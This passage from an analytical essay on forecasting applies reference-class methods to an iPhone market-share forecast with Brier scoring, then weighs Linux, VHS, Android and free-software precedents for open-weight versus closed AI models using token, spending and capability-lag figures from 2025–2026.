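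Jovanovic and Tse (2007), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, report that most industries nevertheless have a shakeout, and that it tends to come sooner where technology improves quickly. Total output usually keeps growing, so a fall in the number of firms doesn't mean demand is falling.

Researchers disagree about why so many firms leave a market. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the disappearance of many American tire makers in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, because firms that failed to adopt new technology had to leave. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson, in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, argue that firms often start leaving long before a dominant design appears, because one product has sold unexpectedly well and its rivals don't know how to respond. The iPhone could fit this account, since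 Nokia and RIM were already struggling to answer it in 2010.

A forecaster in 2010 could have concluded from this research that most of the six main phone systems would probably disappear, but not which ones. If two of the six survive and nothing else is known, each has a 33% chance of being among them. The research also counts companies rather than platforms, and dozens of phone makers survived by using Android even though the number of important platforms fell to two.

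### Choosing the reference class

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a way to combine such records with an expert's judgment, which later researchers developed into *reference-class forecasting*. Their example was an editor predicting the sales of a book. The editor first chooses a set of similar books and finds out how sales varied among them, then makes an intuitive forecast for the new book. Next, the editor estimates how well such forecasts have matched actual sales, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The final step moves the forecast towards the average for the class:

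corrected forecast = class average + match × (intuitive forecast − class average)

Suppose an analyst expects the iPhone to have 30% of the market in ten years, while similar products ended with 10% on average. If the match between the analyst's past forecasts and the actual results is 0.4, the corrected forecast is 10 + 0.4 × (30 − 10), or 18%. If the past forecasts were worthless, the match would be 0 and the corrected forecast would be 10%.

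The result depends on which class is chosen, and the iPhone belongs to many. It was a late entrant to the phone market, one of six competing systems, an expensive product and an Apple product. A narrow class contains only a few close matches, and broadening it adds cases that may have little in common with the iPhone.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock faced the same problem when choosing questions about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used 42 questions about countries and groups that might plausibly do so within 25 years. The answer to five was yes, a base rate of 12%. If both rounds of the study had covered all of the world's roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been about 1%. Both rates are correct, but 1% would be a poor starting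 point for a forecast about Pakistan.

Tetlock also ran a team in a four-year forecasting tournament that began in 2011 with funding from an American intelligence agency. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) reports that his advice from that work includes balancing the "outside view", which starts from similar cases, with the "inside view", which starts from the details of the new case.

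In experiments during the tournament, some forecasters took less than an hour of training in how to look for comparison classes, along with several other techniques. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2016 that this training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, though comparison classes may account for only part of the improvement. Most of the tournament's questions also had answers within about a year, while a platform contest takes much longer to settle.

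### Accuracy over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues have tested much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts and other well-informed people to estimate the probabilities of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups answered questions about nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group also answered some about changes to national borders.

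The researchers scored each answer by its squared error, also called the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Average squared error | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
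| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Both groups beat the base rate on borders, and the experts clearly beat it on nuclear weapons. The base rates were hard to beat because the researchers calculated them from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance.

Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, and error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. Long-range forecasts can therefore contain useful information, but how much depends on the subject.

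Long-range forecasting is probably harder for phones than these results suggest. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose events that are rare and develop slowly, such as border changes. Symbian's share of smartphone sales, by contrast, fell from more than a third to almost none in about three years. The groups were also small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

The study also found that people tended to raise their probabilities too little as the forecast period grew longer. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

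### A forecast for the iPhone as of January 2011

Suppose a forecaster in January 2011 wants to know whether iOS will have at least 10% of world smartphone shipments in 2020. Apple's share is about 16%. To avoid a later dispute over which figure counts, the forecaster decides now to settle the question with IDC's estimate for the whole of 2020.

The forecaster next writes a rule for choosing precedents before looking at how they ended. Each must be a platform or format that didn't lead its market but had roughly 10% of unit sales or more. The forecaster then checks whether it still had 10% eight to ten years later. There are eight such cases from five markets, though the early figures for some markets, especially music players, are rough.

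| Market | Platform and starting year | What had happened eight to ten years later | At least 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | Apple's computers, 1984 | Share had fallen below 10% | No |
| Video recorders | Sony's Betamax, 1978 | VHS had almost the whole market | No |
| Game consoles | Sega, 1991 | Sega had stopped making consoles | No |
| Game consoles | Nintendo, 2000 | The Wii was selling very well | Yes |
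| Game consoles | Microsoft's Xbox, 2002 | One of three large platforms | Yes |
| Music players | Apple's iPod, 2002 | Market leader | Yes |
| Browsers | Internet Explorer, 1996 | Market leader | Yes |
| Browsers | Netscape, 1999 | Almost no users | No |

With so few cases, a forecaster who starts with no idea of the success rate can estimate it as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). The forecaster shouldn't use the raw percentage, because if the only case were a failure, it would imply that success was impossible. The same formula gives 67% for a repeat of an outcome seen once.

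| Cases in the set | Successes | Estimated chance for iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's computers | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Apple's computers and Betamax | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Apple's computers, Betamax, Sega and Netscape | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Apple's computers and the iPod | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The three consoles | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| All eight, treating each new console as a new platform | 2 of 8 | 30% |
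| All eight, treating Firefox as a continuation of Netscape | 5 of 8 | 60% |

The estimate ranges from 17% to 60%. The lowest figure comes from a set of products famous for losing, so the set breaks the rule of choosing cases before checking their outcomes.

The last two rows use the same eight cases but define them differently. Nintendo's console of 2000 and the first Xbox were no longer sold in shops by 2010, but their makers had replaced them with new consoles. Netscape's browser had also disappeared, but its code had led to Firefox, which had more than a fifth of the browser market. Apple was updating iOS every year without making customers replace all their apps, which is a reason to count a platform's successors as the same platform. The forecaster starts from 50%.

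These eight cases contain less information than eight unrelated ones would. Three come from the console market, and Netscape failed largely because Internet Explorer succeeded.

The next step is to adjust for measurable differences between the iPhone and the precedents. This is easiest with odds, where a probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1.

- **Apps and buyers.** Suppose the forecaster finds most of the popular iPhone apps on Android too, and sales records show that most people choose their own phones. Both make it easier for two platforms to coexist. The forecaster doubles the odds to 2.
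- **Money and distribution.** Apple is very profitable, and Verizon is about to start selling the iPhone. The forecaster multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives 3.
- **Price and growth.** Cheap Android phones will probably bring in most new buyers. If the market grows to a billion phones a year, Apple will have to sell 100 million to keep 10%, compared with about 47 million in the calendar year 2010. The forecaster halves the odds to 1.5.

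Odds of 1.5 equal a probability of 60%. The forecaster can measure the differences, but eight cases are too few to show how much each difference should count, so the multipliers are judgments. If the multiplier for price were one-quarter instead of one-half, the forecast would be 43%.

A forecast of 60% also implies that the iPhone's share has about a 5% chance each year of falling below 10% for good. The forecaster can ask whether this seems reasonable, given that the iPhone would have to lose more than a third of its share.

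The forecaster should also write down which events would change the forecast, and by how much, before any of them happens.

| Event | New forecast |
|---|---|
| Apple sells a new iPhone for less than $200 without a contract | 80% |
| Courts stop the largest Android phone makers from selling in several big markets | 75% |
| American operators stop subsidizing phones | 50% |
| The iPhone's share over a full year falls below 12% | 35% |
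| A fifth of the most popular apps leave the iPhone or arrive there a year late | 30% |

A single bad quarter isn't on the list, because iPhone sales depend heavily on when Apple releases a new model. Some of the events could happen together. For example, a fall in share might cause developers to leave, so the forecaster shouldn't treat their departure as completely new information.

### Scoring the forecast

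The iPhone had about 16% of world smartphone shipments in 2020, so the event happened. A forecaster who relied on the famous losers and gave it a 15% chance would score (0.15 − 1)², or 0.72. The forecaster who gave it a 60% chance would score (0.60 − 1)², or 0.16, which is much better. If the iPhone had fallen below 10%, the scores would have been 0.02 and 0.36, and the first forecaster would have done better.

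That outcome was plausible. IDC put the iPhone's share just above 10% in the second quarter of 2019, so a slightly different question could have had a different answer. One of the planned updates would also have made the forecast worse. American operators largely replaced subsidies with monthly installments between 2013 and 2016, and a forecaster who then changed the forecast to 50% would have scored 0.25.

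This example shows how to carry out the procedure, but it isn't evidence that the procedure works. Anyone who builds such an example now knows that the iPhone survived and can choose cases and multipliers that lead to 60%, even without meaning to. A test would need forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

Testing a forecaster's probabilities would also require many questions. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 60% will get a Brier score of 0.24 on average, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If the true probability is 60% each time, it would take about 20 unrelated questions to show with reasonable confidence that forecasts of 60% are better than forecasts of 15%. Platform shifts are too rare to provide that many, so a forecaster would have to include questions about smaller markets and shorter periods.

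## The same comparisons applied to open and closed AI models

The contest between open and closed AI models is still undecided, so a forecaster can apply the same precedents to it without knowing the outcome. That is no longer possible with the phone market, where two platforms are known to have survived.

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps control of it and charges customers to use it. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so other companies can run it, adapt it and sell access to it. American companies lead in closed models and Chinese companies have pulled ahead in open ones, as Gold reported in *Open vs. closed* (2026).

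### Servers, video recorders, phones and free software

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He recalled that the big technology companies had once developed their own closed versions of Unix, an operating system for powerful computers, and that Linux had overtaken them all. Linux was popular at first because it was cheap and easy to modify, and later became the better product as well. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way.

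*Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison from experience. Lorica had watched Linux displace Solaris, the Unix that Sun Microsystems sold with its servers, and he admits to a bias toward open source. He argues that open models only have to be good enough, and cites a comparison in which an open model did nearly as well as two Anthropic models at about a fifth of the cost per task. Once the weights are public, several companies can run the same model and compete on price.

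Linux is a precedent for two outcomes. It replaced Solaris on servers but never got beyond a few percent of desktop PCs, though it was free there too. Companies that bought servers employed engineers who could move programs from one kind of Unix to another, while most desktop users wanted programs written for Windows. AI has both kinds of customer: developers who connect their own software to a model, and people who use ChatGPT or a coding assistant as a finished product.

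*The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026) reports an argument by Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, that the VHS video format beat Betamax because its developer, JVC, licensed it widely, and that open AI could likewise succeed by being cheap, good enough and available everywhere. Cox nevertheless thinks the most likely result is a combination of open and closed models, like Android and the iPhone. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, because the self-reinforcing process that favored VHS ended with one format. Forecasting coexistence therefore requires a reason why that process would stop earlier in AI.

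In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares open AI models to free software. He notes that software companies in the 1990s feared free software would destroy their profits, but many of them instead earned money from related products and services, such as support, databases and later cloud computing. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud service. Taboga expects open models to shift profit within the AI industry in the same way, from the models to the services built around them. Companies that sell little besides a model could still lose heavily.

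Some of the people who cite these precedents would benefit if AI followed them. Zuckerberg complained in his letter about Apple's limits on Meta's apps, and he didn't want to depend on another company's platform again. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, published a letter that compared open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed it. An interested party can still be right, but its interest is another reason to check a precedent instead of accepting the most familiar one.

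### Meta after the Linux letter

In his letter, Zuckerberg also wrote that he expected Meta's Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

In October 2026 Meta launched a closed model, Muse Wonder, that was close to the best available. Three days later it published the weights of a weaker one, Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that two Apple desktop computers can run the model. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models released months earlier. Lambert thinks it is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced.

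The license is also more restrictive than Linux's, which lets any company use and sell the software. According to Lambert, a company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can build Muse Spark Open into its products. Other users must accept Meta's rules on permitted uses and display the words "Built with Muse".

Open models generally give outsiders less than Linux does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can adapt these models but can't rebuild them.

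### Share of use and share of money

AI companies measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Taboga estimated token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models. The closed models in the table are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four US labs, trillion tokens | Their share |
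|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two-thirds, although their volume grew to nearly 40 times its original level. The other 77% in July included other companies' closed models as well as open ones.

Almost all the change in share came in the last six months. The table starts in the week the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that convinced many people that cheap Chinese models would take over. A year later, the closed models' share had fallen by only two percentage points. Someone who then concluded that open models could not win customers would have been wrong within six months.

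OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the service handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, up from 5.4 trillion in a week a year earlier. Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, sent 79% of tokens by November. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times, so token counts reflect long automated jobs more than the number of people using a model.

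OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the whole market. It attracts developers who compare models and are willing to switch, because they can often change models there by editing a single setting, while someone who wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. It is also fairly small. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's own service for developers at the end of March. OpenAI's service was therefore handling about 140 trillion tokens a week in March, not counting ChatGPT, which is more than twice OpenRouter's total in July.

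The spending figures come from the cloud company Vercel, whose AI Gateway also passes requests to many models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives the figures for April and June, and Vercel published the July figures a month later. The August figures are from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
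|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October heise online (2026) reported that the open models' share of tokens had passed 70%.

The August figures imply that customers paid about eight times as much for a token from a closed model as for one from an open model. A study of OpenRouter that Taboga cites found a similar gap between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens. Since the price gap was already that wide in 2025, it can't by itself explain why customers moved to open models in 2026. They probably moved because open models had improved. Cloutier and colleagues say that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, can do many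 of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

The companies' revenues were even further apart than their shares of spending on the gateway. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had about $300 million in June, according to a report that Taboga cites. That figure predates K3 and excludes what other companies earn by running Moonshot's models.

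This division of tokens and money looks like the phone market, where Android has most of the users and Apple most of the profit. Lorica says that outcome is how his forecast could fail. But phone market shares changed over years, while open models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than tripled in two months.

Open models can also reduce closed models' revenue without taking their customers. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. If a customer stays with Claude because Anthropic has matched a cheaper offer, token counts show no gain for open models.

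### How far open models are behind

Companies can charge more for closed models partly because the best of them are still better than the best open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. A version of Claude had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

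This figure depends on the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The gap at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so these four releases show no steady trend.

In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one well-known index. The line reached zero on December 3, 2026. On that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. He used a different index, designed for comparisons over time, but the open models had clearly not caught up. Dborin himself had doubted the projection. When he repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months.

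Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. A trend based on three eras could easily be a coincidence. Their account also implies that the gap would widen again if a closed lab made another breakthrough.

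Mozilla's report helps show what a lead of a few months is worth to a customer. It uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). In practice, Mozilla says, both kinds can do tasks of under eight hours and neither can do tasks of more than twelve. Customers have a reason to pay extra for a closed model for tasks in between.

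The gap also varies by type of work. In September, Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites. In a test of professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 was ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

### Stock prices and bond yields

Taboga compared investors' reactions to the release of two open models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The comparison used changes in share prices over a few days around each release.

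| | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese lab | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab | not yet listed | −35.1% |

R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. They were wrong, at least over the next year, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion. Kimi K3 cost $15, which was less than the best American models but not dramatically less. It was mainly bad news for other Chinese labs that sold similar models and little else. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models but have many other businesses, fell about 1%.

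This pattern fits Taboga's precedent, but he doesn't claim that the releases caused all of these changes. Both releases came during earnings season, and the second coincided with a general fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers many more releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. It measures how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Around closed releases, the 30-year yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend. Around open releases, it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. The effect was close to zero when all the releases were pooled.

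The difference between open and closed releases remained in most of Björkegren's checks, including when he left out individual releases. Neither the models' quality nor the nationality of the open models' developers explained it. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests he could not distinguish it from the trend.

The result is hard to interpret. Open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would push yields up. Investors may also expect faster growth or greater danger from open models, and in theory either belief would raise long-term yields. Or the release dates may have coincided with other news. The sample is small and ends before open models became popular in 2026. Even if the effect is real, bond yields can't show whether open or closed models will have more customers.

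### Changing models is easy

A household that switched between VHS and Betamax had to replace its recorder and tapes. AI models mostly accept the same plain-language instructions, and many customers use several at once. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that large applications on the company's gateway use more than 30 models on average, and that their owners show no loyalty to particular open-model labs. In *Teams are moving to new models*, Cawley (2026) puts the half-life of a model on the gateway at six weeks.

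In other cases, switching is harder because customers may have to leave behind saved conversations and coding tools connected to a company's own systems, according to Taboga. Running an open model also takes work. Mozilla found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and developers in its survey complained most about the cost of computing. But a large enough saving can still justify switching. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

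With multi-homing on this scale, network effects are unlikely to give one model the whole market. That weakens the VHS comparison, but the present division could still be unstable. In the three-number market model used earlier for phones, *t* measured how strongly buyers preferred one product to the other, and *b* measured the network effect. Suppose that *b* is zero and *t* is only 0.2, because customers care about little except price and quality. A product with an advantage of 0.1 would have 75% of the market, and one with an advantage of 0.2 would have all of it. It would lose those customers just as quickly if the advantage passed to a rival.

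The current division between open and closed AI models roughly matches the comparison with phones, but the cause may be different. Android and the iPhone could both survive because people had different tastes and the popular apps were available on both. Many companies use both open and closed models because they send routine work to cheap open models and hard work to expensive closed ones. If open models became good enough for the hard work too, companies would no longer have this reason to pay for closed ones.

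### The next version is expensive

Linux is a good precedent for how an existing open model spreads, but a weaker one for how the next model is developed. A programmer can improve Linux by changing a few lines of code, and everyone can then use the improvement. People can adapt an open model to a special purpose, but making a much better one usually requires a new training run. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of training at about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported only $5.6 million for the model underlying R1, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

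Developers of open models might avoid some of this cost by training on a closed model's answers, which is called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. The accusation is disputed. If distillation works well, competitors can cheaply get much of each advance that a closed lab pays for.

Taboga gives a reason why copying a model may work badly for long tasks. Suppose the copy has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what the original would have done. The chance of at least one departure is about 10% over ten steps and about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) over 100. The copy was trained only on situations that the original reached, so it may be unable to recover from its own mistakes. This weakness would matter because customers pay the most for closed models in long tasks. But a developer can train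 the copy further, and open models have kept getting better at such tasks.

### The companies that pay can stop

Linux also had corporate backing. IBM announced it would invest $1 billion in Linux in 2001, because it sold servers and services to companies that used Linux. If IBM had stopped, other companies and volunteers could have continued developing the same code. If the developer of an open model loses interest, the model remains available but will be out of date within months.

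Meta shows how quickly such a company can change its plans. Patience points out that Meta earns nothing directly from either Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open and has no cloud business to sell them through. Other developers have begun to ask for money. DeepSeek raised its output prices in August 2026 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in list prices for open models. Lambert reports that several developers now require companies that resell their models to share the revenue.

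Lorica answers this worry well. Chipmakers and cloud companies make more money when capable models are cheap, so they have a lasting reason to pay for some. Google gave Android away for a similar reason, improved it for years and never sold a better system. But Google, Meta and OpenAI now give away some models and keep their best ones closed. With sponsors like these, open models could remain common but always a little behind closed ones.

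### Limits on chips and on models

The contest between open and closed AI models depends more heavily on governments than any of the contests used as precedents. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten in August 2026 were Chinese, and the United States limits China's access to advanced chips. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but this was only a minor inconvenience for Linux developers, who had to distribute some code from other countries.

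Limits on chips affect future models more than existing ones. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing capacity. Companies elsewhere can run Kimi on their own chips once they have its weights, but Moonshot still needs chips to train Kimi's successor. A Chinese restriction on exporting new weights would affect only future models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

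Governments that buy AI can also restrict it. Australia and the Czech Republic have banned DeepSeek's products from government systems. American officials told Gold in August that they were not planning to ban Chinese models, and the government's voluntary review of new models before release covered only closed ones. Closed models also carry political risk. Ma reports that security concerns led the US government to effectively block Anthropic's most powerful models for several weeks in 2026. A company that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

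### Is AI another platform shift?

All of these comparisons assume that earlier technology markets can be precedents for AI. If generative AI is another platform shift, as Evans believes, forecasters can expect many early ideas to fail and the leaders of the previous platform to struggle. But earlier shifts are little help in predicting whether open or closed products will succeed, because Windows, the web and the iPhone were open in different ways and all succeeded.

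AI models may be components rather than platforms, which would weaken the comparison with phones. Phone owners know which system they have, and developers write apps for it. People who use a company's AI assistant may not know which model it uses, and the company can replace that model quickly. If models are components, their market may develop more like the market for databases or memory chips, and platform competition may occur among products such as coding agents. A closed product can use an open model, so closed products and open models could both succeed.

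The deeper objection is that AI, unlike Windows, can help build its successors. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but competing engineers could all buy the same ones. A lab with the best AI model can use it for months before anyone else has access.

Suppose a closed lab is four months ahead, and its unreleased model lets it do in nine months what takes its rivals twelve. It will be eight months ahead after one year and twelve months ahead after two. If the lab instead sells that model to everyone as soon as it is ready, its lead shrinks to three months, because its rivals can now do four months' work in three. The effect of self-improvement on this market therefore depends largely on how long labs keep their best models to themselves.

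Earlier platforms had no close equivalent to this, because a lead in users or apps did not make Microsoft's programmers think faster. Despite this objection, the precedents still have some use, because customers will still compare prices and someone will still have to pay for open models. Raschka's figures don't yet show open models falling further behind at each release. But they cover only public models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

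### What each precedent predicts for 2027

The comparisons are easy to defend if no one specifies what evidence would count against them, so the table turns each into a forecast for December 2027. The shares refer to a gateway such as Vercel's, which is useful because it records both tokens and spending, though its customers switch models more easily than most.

| Precedent | Forecast for December 2027 | Result that would count against it |
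|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris | Open models have most of the spending as well as most of the tokens | Closed models still have most of the spending |
| VHS and Betamax | One family of open models has almost the whole market | Several families each have more than 10% of tokens |
| Android and the iPhone | Open models have most of the tokens and closed models most of the spending | Either side has most of both |
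| Open-source software in the 1990s | Profit has moved from models to the services around them | Companies earn most of their AI profit by selling access to a model alone |

The last forecast can come true alongside any of the others, but testing it requires company accounts rather than figures from a gateway. In August 2026, open models received 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, which matched the forecast from phones. For the Linux forecast to come true, their share of spending would have to exceed 50%. It would be about 53% if their share of tokens reached 90% and a closed token still cost eight times as much as an open one.

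A forecaster should also record how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag grew from three months to more than a year, the most likely explanations would be that a closed lab's own models were speeding up its research, that the developers of open models had lost access to chips, or that their sponsors had stopped funding them. None of the four precedents predicts such a lag.
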